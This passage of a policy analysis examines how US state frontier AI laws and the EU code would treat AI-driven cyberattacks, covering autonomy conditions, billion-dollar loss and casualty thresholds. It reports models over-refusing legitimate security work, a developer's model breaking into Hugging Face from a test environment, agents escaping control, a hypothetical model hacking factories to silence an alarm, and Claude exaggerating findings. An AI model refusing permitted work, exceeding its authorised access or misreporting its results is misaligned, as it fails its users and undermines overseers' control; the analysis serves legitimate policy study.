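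Wording explained part of this. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the others. They also refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent from those who didn't mention it. The researchers suggest models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too.

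The study is limited because it used models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) and counted vague answers as refusals along with outright ones. But the problem persisted in 2026, when O'Connor and Roccia spent weeks testing Anthropic's Fable model and found that even slightly security-related questions caused the system to switch to the older Opus 4.8.

Supporters of the laws can reply that no frontier AI law required these refusals. The companies chose the safeguards, and the models in the student competition came out before SB 53 took effect. The objection is weak against a duty to assess and disclose, but much stronger against a duty to reduce risk, because refusing requests is an easy way to comply. A regulator may hear about an attack that a model helped with, but will probably never hear that a clinic's contractor was refused help.

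Developers could instead try to sort defenders from attackers. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on what models should refuse, and that models can't reliably verify whether a user has permission. It suggests that an agent should check what system it is working on and always refuse to help with offensive techniques in government, healthcare, power-grid and transport settings. That rule would block both an intruder in a hospital's network and the hospital's own testers. Giving the strongest models only to vetted users avoids this problem for large organisations, but small ones, such as the clinics' contractor, may never pass the vetting.

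In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 widely and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. Nobody could check the nationality behind every request, so both models went offline worldwide. O'Connor says 76 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, which it did in less than three weeks. He also cites Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had read the research behind the directive and said the model had only done the "find, fix, and test" work that defenders do every day. The directive was not a frontier AI law, but it shows how much defenders can lose when a government restricts access to a capable model.

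### The target's defences

An exploit for the backup program is useless against a clinic that has installed the update. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, warn that some systems, including old banking and airline systems, may not be repaired quickly enough, and that "a few years of constant hacks" may follow before continuous patching becomes normal. profserious writes that the difficulty has moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

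Critics conclude that governments should focus on protecting the targets of cyberattacks. Rescorla would start with hospitals, transport, power and water, and with widely used open-source software whose maintainers have tiny budgets. He thinks public money and guidance could be very effective there, because many operators lack the staff to secure their systems.

This is a good argument for funding defences, but a government can do that and regulate developers too. Slow repairs also make advance warning more valuable. The objection applies to American damage thresholds at least as much as to the EU's capability test, because losses depend on how many clinics ignore the update.

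### The criminal law that already exists

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that large-scale cyberattacks are already a crime under section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, the main federal computer-crime statute. It argued that the state should penalise bad conduct instead of singling out AI technology, which it said would bring "little marginal benefit". The firm had a financial interest in the outcome, since it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, but it was right on the narrow legal point that such attacks are crimes whether or not a model helped.

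Prosecution comes after the theft, though, and requires a culprit the police can identify and arrest. Many extortion gangs operate from countries that won't hand them over. The statute also punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, so it fits a thief better than an AI company whose model attacks someone during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed its part in it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, so the law had some force, but the lawsuit came too late to make anyone test the model before the intrusion.

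The firm also warned that lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists useless. That could easily happen with cyber capability, now that most strong coding models have some hacking skill. The EU code partly guards against this by requiring measurable tiers, so a company must show which tier its model has reached as well as state that a risk exists.

### Why these critics object less to incident reports

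Most of these arguments are much weaker against a trigger based on incidents. If a model has already broken into the clinics, nobody has to predict an attack from a test result or guess how good the defences were. A software maker that uses a model to find and repair its own flaw has no incident to report. Developers would also have less reason to refuse security work in general, though some might still do so to avoid filing reports.

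Narayanan and Kapoor proposed something close to an incident trigger in 2024. They would require whoever hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. Misuse is easier to recognise from an account's whole history than from a single request, and an attack that has already happened can be evidence of what the user intended. The rule also partly answers open developers' complaint, because the duty falls on the host rather than the model's developer. But it would not stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because the duty to monitor and report would fall on him.

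Relying on incidents delays the response. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the warning in the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared" if abilities jump suddenly. The events of 2026 partly support this. Weeks before the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, the UK institute's tests showed that models could carry out a complete network attack. But a skill test would not have predicted that the attack would come from a developer's own test environment, without a criminal involved.

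### Who changed position after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's change was the most visible, but it was a move towards reporting intrusions. Its proposed amendment to SB 53 would not make hacking skill a trigger, so a company could support it while agreeing with every objection in this section.

Others did not change their position. Kudelski Security called the reaction to the Hugging Face incident "more hysterics than reality", while granting that AI was making real advances in offensive security. Most of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 declined to comment or didn't reply when Mission Local contacted them. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets. Khanna still wants regulation, but by a federal AI Safety Institute with authority over reinforcement learning, the reward-based training he blames for the incident.

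## Must the AI act without a human?

Any law with a cyber trigger has to settle how much of an attack the model must carry out by itself. Suppose five factories in California make most of the state's insulin and run on the same control software. A cyberattack changes the temperatures in all five and ruins $1.2 billion of insulin. The target and the loss would meet the requirements of SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, so whether the attack counts under each law depends on how the attacker and the model divided the work.

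### The wording compared

| Text | Wording | How much may a person direct the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, cyber clause | "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" | Any amount |
| SB 1047, crime clause | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A little |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | "no meaningful human intervention" | Not in any meaningful way |
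| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Not in any meaningful way |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | Not in any meaningful way, unless the model helped with a cyber weapon |
| EU code | "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Any amount |

The "no meaningful" supervision standard in SB 53 is harder to meet than the "limited" supervision standard in the crime clause of the LegiPlex copy of SB 1047. A hacker who checks on a model twice during a two-day attack is giving it limited supervision, which would have satisfied the SB 1047 clause. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether either check was meaningful. On the natural reading, one meaningful intervention takes the attack outside the definition, even if nobody was watching the rest of the time.

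The US House text of the FRONTIER Act drops the word "supervision". This probably changes little, since a person who supervises a model is also overseeing it.

Some summaries of the state laws alter the phrase "meaningful human oversight". Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* drops "meaningful" and gives it as "no human oversight". Under that version, an attacker could put an attack outside the law by glancing at the screen once, which probably wouldn't be enough under the actual wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* shortens the item to "autonomous cyberattack". The law firm Goodwin (2025) keeps the full phrase but doesn't explain it, and neither does the act.

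### Why help counts for weapons but not for cyberattacks

Suppose a man with no training wants to release chlorine gas in a town. A model could give him expert help in making the gas, or coach him through hacking a water-treatment plant and opening its chlorine tanks. Either way, the gas seriously injures 60 people. SB 53 counts the risk of the home-made gas, because expert-level help with a chemical weapon is enough. It doesn't count the hack as a cyberattack, because the man was in charge throughout. The attorney general might argue that the model helped release a chemical weapon, but the plant's chlorine was a disinfectant until he misused it, and the act doesn't define "chemical weapon".

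A model can't grow a virus or fill a canister without people or laboratory equipment, so the weapons item would cover almost nothing if it were limited to what models do alone. A cyberattack consists of commands, and a model can send all of them. This difference explains why the weapons item covers help, but not why the cyber item leaves it out.

The drafters gave no reason on the record for changing the cyber wording. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September 2025, and the wording changed in one of those rounds. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day.

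The official justification for the list of dangers supports counting the help an AI gives a person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the July hearing, said that each item on the list used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might tell a user which pathogens are deadliest, but a model can guide the user in making a new one. As evidence, the committee cited an MIT exercise in which students without specialist training got round chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

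The committee reported that AI lowers technical barriers for hackers, including state-sponsored ones, which is again a claim about people using a model. The International AI Safety Report, which the committee summarised in September, lists cyberattacks under malicious use, meaning deliberate misuse by people, rather than malfunctions. The findings at the start of the enacted law, in AGORA's copy, list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the sources of catastrophic risk. A lawyer could cite that finding to argue for a broad reading of "meaningful", but the finding can't restore the word "assist".

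The split in SB 53's definition between a model's help and its own conduct may come from Newsom's working group. A California Senate press release from Wiener's office quotes the group as saying that evidence had grown for both weapons risks "for novices" and "loss of control concerns", which match the two parts of the definition. The drafters may have put cyberattacks with loss of control because the group's evidence on hacking was less clear, but this is a guess.

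### Five attacks on the insulin factories

A hacker might ask the model to write one exploit for the control software and do everything else himself. SB 53 doesn't cover this, because the model wrote code and the hacker carried out the attack. SB 1047 might have covered it, if a court had accepted the code as "precise instructions". The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the exploit is a "cyber weapon" and the help was not publicly available. The EU code requires the developer to assess whether its model can write such exploits well enough to make large attacks significantly easier, whether or not an attack has taken place.

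If the model instead runs the commands itself, but only after the hacker approves each one, it is conducting the attack, so SB 1047's cyber clause applies. SB 53 wouldn't cover the attack if a skilled hacker read every command, because he would clearly be supervising. A novice might approve 2,000 commands in an evening, a few seconds apart, without understanding any of them. He could still stop the attack, but if a court decided that his approvals weren't meaningful, SB 53 would cover it. The law would then be more likely to cover attackers who knew less, and it would regain some of the coverage it lost when the drafters deleted "assist".

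A hacker could also pick the factories and leave nearly everything else to the model, which works for two days and asks permission only before entering the network and before changing the temperatures. This is where the application of SB 53 is least clear. A court could focus on the share of the work, of which the hacker did almost none, or on the consequences, since no insulin would have spoiled without his approval. A developer would emphasise that approval, and the word "intervention" in SB 53 supports its argument.

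If the hacker tells the model to ruin as much of the company's stock as it can and then leaves it unsupervised, SB 53 probably applies, because nobody oversaw the crime even though he chose it. A bill on autonomous weapons in the U.S. Congress addresses the same problem by treating a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". SB 53 has no equivalent of "once activated" or "further", so a developer could argue that setting the goal was itself a meaningful intervention. The committee's analysis weakens that argument, because it described the danger as models that operate with "minimal or no human prompting". The weapons bill also counts some systems as autonomous even when an operator supervises them, whereas meaningful supervision takes a cyberattack outside SB 53.

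Finally, there may be no attacker. For example, a model being tested on a chemistry problem could break into the factories to find a data sheet, then disable the temperature controls to silence an alarm. Every American text in the table below covers this case. Under the EU code, a developer would more naturally assess it as loss of control.

| What the person does | SB 1047 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU code |
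|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for one exploit | Unclear | No | Yes, if the exploit is a cyber weapon | Yes, if the model makes large attacks significantly easier |
| Approves every command | Yes | No for an expert, unclear for a novice | Yes, if the model helped with a cyber weapon; otherwise as in SB 53 | Same |
| Picks the target and approves a few decisions | Yes | Unclear | Same | Same |
| Sets a goal and leaves | Yes | Probably | Probably | Same |
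| Nobody directs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as loss of control |

### Whose supervision, and when it matters

The state laws don't specify whose oversight counts. Oversight by the hacker, the developer's monitoring staff or the factories' security team might qualify. If one of the developer's employees saw an alert and watched for an hour before acting, the developer might claim that the attack had human oversight. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would excuse a developer for watching an attack and failing to stop it.

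Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt by defining "meaningful". They might require, for instance, that a person understood what the model was about to do and had time to prevent it. Under that test, the novice's 2,000 approvals would not be meaningful, but the hacker's permission to change the temperatures would be. New York's new AI office could probably adopt such a definition by regulation, while California would need to amend its statute.

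The doubt matters less before a model's release than after an attack. A developer planning for foreseeable risks can't know which customers will supervise the model. If the model can break into the factories from start to finish, somebody will foreseeably let it run unsupervised, so the developer has to consider that risk even if most attackers would keep watch. Before release, the autonomy condition mainly excuses developers whose models help attackers a great deal but can't finish an attack alone. Such models will become rarer as AI improves.

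Whether an attack must be reported under SB 53's cyber item depends on what people did during it, regardless of how capable the model is.

### Two theories of where a catastrophe would come from

People who favour the autonomy condition expect the worst harm from models that act on their own. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, raised this concern after the Hugging Face attack, saying in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI* that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions. Many copies of a model can work at once, without the fatigue, loss of nerve or fear of arrest that can stop a human attacker.

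Those who would count help expect the worst harm from people who already want to damage factories and power grids but lack the skill.

People directed the best-documented attacks of 2025. In August, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude against at least 17 organisations. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points. The campaign closely resembles the case in which SB 53 is least clear, where a hacker picks the factories and approves a few decisions. Anthropic had detected it in mid-September, as legislators were passing the bill.

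The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate. The company also said that Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings, so the hackers had to check its work. As long as models make such mistakes, attackers have a reason to stay involved.

The evidence for the autonomy theory was weaker in 2025, when the committee's examples came from experiments, such as one in which models losing at chess tried to hack their opponents. The evidence became much stronger in 2026 with the network simulations at the UK's AI Security Institute, the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's repeated loss of control over its agents.

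None of these attacks is known to have caused losses near $1 billion, so both theories are still forecasts. The number of cases on each side is also a poor guide, because attacks that people direct are probably undercounted. Developers keep detailed logs of their own tests and can watch customers who use models on their servers, but they can't see what a criminal does with a downloaded model.

The evidence supports counting both attacks an AI carries out on its own and attacks it helps people carry out, more than it supports counting only one kind. SB 1047 and the July FRONTIER Act both do this. The objection that counting help would cover ordinary crime is serious for a law with no minimum loss. It is much weaker for SB 53, because the $1 billion threshold already excludes ordinary crime and the developer's model must have contributed materially to the harm.

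### What evidence would favour each rule

Uplift trials on a copy of the insulin factories' network could help settle the dispute. If novices with a model got no further than novices with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, there would be little reason to count a model's help to attackers. If only the novices with the model could reach the temperature controls, it would be hard to defend treating cyberattacks differently from weapons. Researchers would have to repeat the trials with new models and include skilled attackers, since a model might save an expert months of work while doing little for a beginner.

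Investigations of real attacks would provide another test. If a gang that had never managed more than stealing passwords shut down a factory with a model's help, that would strengthen the case for counting help to human attackers. The case for the autonomy condition would be stronger if the most damaging attacks came from models that nobody was directing, while human attackers achieved about as much as before.

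Investigators might also find that they usually can't tell which actions a human approved, especially when the attacker ran a downloaded model on his own computer and deleted the logs. That would be a reason to drop the condition whichever theory is right, because developers could rarely know whether they had to report.

California's yearly incident summaries won't provide much of this evidence, because developers don't have to report attacks that a person meaningfully supervised. A low count therefore wouldn't show that such attacks are rare, and legislators would have to rely on company threat reports, police investigations and tests by bodies such as the UK institute.

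## Can cyber losses reach a billion dollars in a single incident?

Even if a model carries out a cyberattack alone, American state laws count it only if it does enough harm. Cyberattacks usually cost money rather than lives, so most cases will depend on whether a single incident causes more than $1 billion in property losses. Several past attacks cost more than that in total, but much of the cost was lost business, often spread over thousands of victims. The laws don't make clear whether lost business counts or whether the victims' losses can be combined.

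### What each text adds together

AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires the damaged or lost property to be worth more than $1 billion and all of the harm to come from "a single incident". The act counts intangible property such as databases but not lost share value, and it doesn't define "incident", "damage" or "loss". New York's amended act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), uses the same words, as does Illinois's.

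Some summaries drop the word "property". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives New York's threshold as "more than $1 billion in damage", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortened SB 53's threshold in much the same way. A company that relied on either summary would probably count every cost of an attack and reach the $1 billion threshold much sooner.

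The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate required at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". Lawyers normally use the plural "damages" to mean the compensation a victim can claim, which often includes lost profits. The text did not require the losses to come from a single incident, only from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model, so a prosecutor could have argued that losses from separate attacks by the same model counted together.

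SB 1047 required $500 million of "damage", which under its cyber clause could come from a series of attacks. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the bill's autonomous-crime clause used "damage" for the $500 million and "property damage, or property loss" for one of the crime's qualifying results. Because the clause used both terms, a court could conclude that "damage" alone had a wider meaning.

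SB 1047 would also have adjusted its threshold for inflation every year, but the enacted state laws don't adjust theirs. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in 2036 would be worth about $744 million in 2026 money, so the threshold will slowly become easier to meet. California's yearly review doesn't cover the threshold. New York's new AI office must include any "recommended updates" to the law in its annual reports from January 2028, which could include a new threshold.

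### Which cyber losses are property losses

No court appears to have interpreted these phrases in any of the AI laws. Insurance disputes and the federal computer-crime statute offer some guidance, though they don't bind a court reading SB 53.

A ransom is the simplest case of a property loss, because money is property and a firm that pays an extortionist loses it. SB 53 also lists theft and extortion among the qualifying crimes, which would make little sense if stolen money didn't count as a loss.

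Wiped or scrambled data would probably count as property damage or loss under SB 53, because the law's threshold doesn't require the damage or loss to be physical and its definition of property includes intangible property. Under ordinary property policies, insurers and their customers have fought over whether ransomware causes "direct physical loss." In 2020 a federal court in Maryland sided with an embroidery business whose computers had slowed down and lost data, but in 2022 Ohio's supreme court ruled against a medical billing company, reasoning that software has no physical existence.

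Copied data is harder to count as a "loss". A thief who copies a hospital's patient records leaves the originals in place, so the hospital still has its property. It then pays for letters to patients, credit monitoring and lawyers. A stolen trade secret is easier to count as a "loss" because it can lose its value once competitors have it.

The cost of rebuilding a damaged system is a normal measure of property damage, but it is less clear that the cost of investigating an intrusion that broke nothing would count. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoids this problem by defining "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and "loss" as including the costs of responding to the attack and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. California's legislators did not adopt that list.

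Whether lost sales count matters most because they are often the largest cost of a cyberattack. During the Covid-19 pandemic, businesses that had closed claimed under their property insurance, and most courts rejected the claims. California's supreme court held in 2024 that such policies generally require a "distinct, demonstrable, physical alteration" of the property. The requirement of physical alteration limits the comparison with SB 53. But SB 53's $1 billion threshold is also measured in damage to property, and a car factory's lost sales are a consequence of the damage to its computers, so on the natural reading they don't count.

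The attorney general could reply that SB 53 tells courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and that a victim who sues over a damaged machine can often recover the profit it would have earned during repairs. The attorney general could also argue that legislators had no need to exclude lost share value unless they thought some purely financial losses would otherwise count. The developer would answer that this exclusion was a precaution, since the committee listed it among changes made to satisfy opponents, and that legislators narrowed the July 2025 text, which had covered damage to "rights in money or property." The developer's reading seems slightly stronger, but a court could accept either.

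### What past attacks cost

Good figures on cyber losses are rare. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, calls independent assessments of cyber costs "near non-existent". Victims and the specialists they hire have the best data but little reason to share it. When companies do publish figures, they differ on which costs to attribute to the attack.

Britain has a partial remedy in the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grew out of the insurance industry's need for a severity scale like the one for hurricanes. Its technical committee has 30 days to rate a major event on a five-point scale, based on the cost to the British economy and the number of people affected.

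The centre put the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in category 3. It estimated the loss at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, most likely £1.9 billion, according to ITPro. Cybersecurity Dive converts this to a range of $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion, with a most likely figure of about $2.5 billion. The estimate covers six kinds of cost, including business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. It excludes any ransom.

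Suppose an unsupervised model had carried out the Jaguar Land Rover attack. It would count as a single incident, because it was one intrusion at one company. The carmaker stopped production for five weeks, and City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain's most expensive cyber attack* reports that analysts expected more than half the cost to fall on the company itself. Half of even the lowest estimate is $1.05 billion, so the attack would pass the threshold on the carmaker's losses alone if lost production counts. If it doesn't, the attack would almost certainly fall short of the threshold, because the centre, as quoted by DW, attributed the "vast majority" of the cost to lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers. Even if that meant only two-thirds, the remaining costs would be about $830 million.

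NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, destroyed data at companies around the world. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time, confirmed to Wired that the White House had put the damage at more than $10 billion. The White House published no method, so the figure is hard to check. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under insurance policies that covered the destruction of data. Its insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that it did not apply. NotPetya is the strongest candidate for meeting SB 53's threshold because it wiped machines and spread by itself from a single release.

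Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, shut down much of its network after a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion, which it classed mostly as direct response costs and the rest as lost business. That total excludes losses to hospitals and doctors who couldn't get paid, some of whom needed advance payments from the federal government. The response costs included rebuilding UnitedHealth's systems, but its published totals don't separate property damage from other expenses.

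The MOVEit attack of 2023 is the hardest to value. A criminal gang used one flaw in a file-transfer program to copy data from more than 2,700 organisations, by the security firm Emsisoft's count, affecting about 95 million people. Multiplying 95 million by IBM's average cost of $165 per stolen record gives over $15 billion, but IBM warns against using that average for very large breaches. Copied records are also the weakest example of property loss.

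| Event | Estimate | Who made it, and how | Would it pass $1 billion in property losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | White House, by an unpublished method | Probably |
| MOVEit, 2023 | More than $15 billion | Emsisoft's count of people multiplied by IBM's average cost per record | Probably not |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth's own accounts, excluding other firms' losses | Unclear |
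| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre, from six measures of cost | Only if lost production counts |

People carried out all four attacks, so none would have met the autonomy condition in the cyber item, but they show that a single attack can cost several billion dollars. An accident in software that many firms share can cost as much. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers worldwide. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre cites an estimate by Parametrix, a firm that insures against such outages, of $5.4 billion in direct costs to Fortune 500 companies, not counting Microsoft. A model that found a way to push its own code through an update like that could do similar damage within hours.

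### Two thousand firms at $600,000 each

A cyberattack could cause over $1 billion in losses without any single firm losing close to that much. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks 2,000 haulage firms that use the same dispatch software. If each firm pays a $150,000 ransom, spends $200,000 replacing wiped systems and loses $250,000 in sales, the losses total $1.2 billion.

SB 53 doesn't require the losses to fall on a single victim. The same sentence sets a casualty threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident, so one incident can have many victims. The text also ties the incident to a model "engaging in conduct", and one course of conduct can hit many targets. However, the July 2025 version of the bill counted losses from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text kept only "incident". A developer would argue that legislators considered counting a whole campaign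 and decided against it.

Whether the attacks count as a single incident probably depends on how the model carried them out. If it found one flaw in the dispatch software and used it on every firm over a weekend, most people would call that one incident. If it spent eight months getting into the firms in different ways, on a single instruction from a criminal who had no further involvement, it would look more like a scheme. If 2,000 customers each told the model to attack one firm and did nothing more, there would be 2,000 incidents involving the same model.

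Courts have long argued about what counts as a single incident in insurance, where a policy's limit often applies to each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed for two occurrences, one for each plane. Juries in 2004 found one occurrence under some policies and two under others, because the wording differed. Under one form, losses from a single cause or a series of similar causes counted as one occurrence.

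Courts in the two largest states with frontier AI laws could also disagree about what counts as one incident. In insurance cases, California courts generally look for the underlying cause. In 1994 a federal appeals court applying California law treated plaster damage in 28 homes as one occurrence because the manufacturer's failure to warn builders had caused all of it. New York's highest court considers how close the events were in time and place and whether they belonged to one chain of causes. In 2007 it held that thousands of asbestos claims against General Electric were separate occurrences, although they all involved the company's failure to warn workers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. But if judges borrow from insurance law, the eight-month campaign could be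 one incident in California and 2,000 in New York.

The next table assumes all $1.2 billion counts. For SB 1047, it uses the autonomous-crime clause because a haulage firm probably isn't critical infrastructure.

| How the model attacks the 2,000 firms | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, over one weekend | Yes | Yes | Probably |
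| Different ways in, over eight months | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| On separate orders from 2,000 customers | Probably | Probably, if the developer could have foreseen and prevented it | No |

If lost sales don't count, the total falls to $700 million. That is below the threshold in every text except SB 1047, and nobody would need to decide how many incidents there were.

### The case for a high fixed sum

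A high threshold keeps ordinary crime outside these laws. Ransomware gangs already attack thousands of firms a year, and criminals will increasingly use AI to do so. If every such loss counted, the word "catastrophic" would lose its meaning, and state agencies would spend their time on cases the police already handle.

Supporters can say the sum also has to come from one incident because any popular model will contribute to many small harms. A model that played a part in 100,000 attacks costing $10,000 each would reach $1 billion without contributing to anything a regulator could call a catastrophe. If the law didn't limit the time period or require the attacks to be connected, every successful developer would eventually reach the threshold.

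Their other argument, that the figure provides certainty, is weaker. A company can easily understand a $1 billion threshold, but it can't easily tell whether an attack has reached it. The developer's logs might record that its model entered 2,000 networks, but not what each haulage firm paid or lost. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but a developer acting in good faith may not discover for months that the losses passed $1 billion. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier, once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but intrusion logs alone may not provide those facts.

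### The case for adding losses together

Most cybercrime damage comes in small amounts. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024 from about 860,000 complaints, an average of less than $20,000. Much of this was fraud that involved no hacking. A billion-dollar threshold that only an attack on a carmaker or a national payments network can reach leaves out attacks on the firms least able to defend themselves.

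AI strengthens this argument. Each intrusion takes a human gang time, so it has reason to prefer large companies. A model can attack 2,000 small firms at once almost as easily as one. The single-incident rule is therefore least likely to catch the attacks that AI makes easier. Counting a connected campaign as a single incident would add little burden for developers, because the autonomy condition already excludes the ordinary gangs that supporters of a high damage threshold worry about, and SB 53's duties are mostly paperwork.

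This seems the better argument, so long as the law requires a real connection between the attacks. The British centre has shown that judging such connections is workable. It treated the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event, for which Leiserson gives an estimate of £270 million to £440 million. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*, the centre grouped them because the same attacker was probably responsible, the attacks came close together, and the methods were similar. It left out the attack on a third retailer, Harrods, because it knew too little about its cause and impact, even though the same group had claimed it.

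### Wording that would settle it

The easiest fix for California would be to restore "scheme, or course of conduct" after "incident". The law would then cover the eight-month campaign, although lawyers could still argue about where a course of conduct ends.

Federal computer-crime law suggests a tighter rule. In cases the government brings, it may add up losses from "a related course of conduct" affecting several computers within one year. An AI law could likewise count together all attacks by the same model within 12 months that share an operator, an instruction or a vulnerability. The haulage firms' losses would then count together in both the weekend attack and the eight-month campaign. They would not if 2,000 unrelated customers had each used a different flaw, so a model wouldn't cross the threshold just by being popular.

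Legislators should use the same amendment to define which losses count. They could list ransoms, repair costs and revenue lost while systems are down, and keep excluding lost share value. Including lost revenue would make the $1 billion threshold easier to meet, so opponents might ask for a higher figure in return.

Leiserson wants American policymakers to encourage a body like the British centre, whose ratings could trigger federal aid after an attack. An AI law could also use such ratings, so that developers wouldn't have to estimate other people's losses. But a rating that takes 30 days would come too late for a reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days. It would suit slower decisions, such as how large a fine should be.

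For reporting, a threshold based on the number of victims would work better than one based on financial losses. A developer can see in its logs that its model entered more than, say, 100 organisations, and can report that within days without knowing what any of them lost.

New York could make some of these changes without new legislation, because its AI office may adopt rules to implement the act. That power probably covers a rule explaining when several attacks form a "single incident", but not one replacing the $1 billion threshold with a count of victims. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. The law expressly lets it make regulations only to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules, so the legislature or the courts would have to decide what "single incident" means there.

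## Can a cyberattack reach the casualty thresholds?

A cyberattack that costs far less than $1 billion can still meet the state laws' thresholds if it kills or seriously injures enough people. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, seems to kill hospital patients. But the best estimates suggest about one death per attack, and investigators can rarely tell which patients would otherwise have lived.

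### Where the numbers came from

SB 1047 did not specify a number for "mass casualties". Emergency planners use "mass-casualty incident" for an event that produces more patients than local services can treat, so a court might have accepted a dozen victims in a small town as enough. The first RAISE Act required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 required more than 100. The enacted state laws require more than 50.

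The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's two analyses of SB 53 don't explain its casualty figures. They also describe the threshold only as a number of deaths, although the bill counted serious injuries too. This omission matters because cyberattacks will probably injure more people than they kill. AGORA's copy of the act uses three undefined terms for physical harm: "serious injury" for the threshold, "bodily injury" for two kinds of reportable incident, and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour rule. If an attack delays a cancer operation by a month and the tumour grows, a court would have to decide whether that is a serious injury.

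A developer must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control if it causes even one death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer and shut down a hospital, the developer would have to report it once a single patient was hurt. If a criminal had instead directed the model to attack the hospital and left it unsupervised, the developer could probably wait to report until more than 50 people were dead or seriously injured.

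### Deaths among Medicare patients

The strongest evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which matches a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to the hospitals' bills to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier working paper of the same name (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

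Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away and so treat different patients, which would skew a comparison of death rates before and during an attack. The researchers therefore studied people who were already in hospital when the attack began, and compared their death rate with that of patients who had recently gone home. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker, so the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals in other parts of the state that had not been attacked. They treated any additional difference at the attacked hospitals as the effect of the attack.

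Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the share of these patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average death rate of about 3.7 percent. The estimate was 1.40 points when they used hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduced the estimates to 1.15 and 1.26 points and made them less certain.

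The evidence has weaknesses. The working paper's first comparison gave an increase of only 0.77 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. McGlave and colleagues also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during an attack may have had only weeks to live, or the effect may have been too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over a month.

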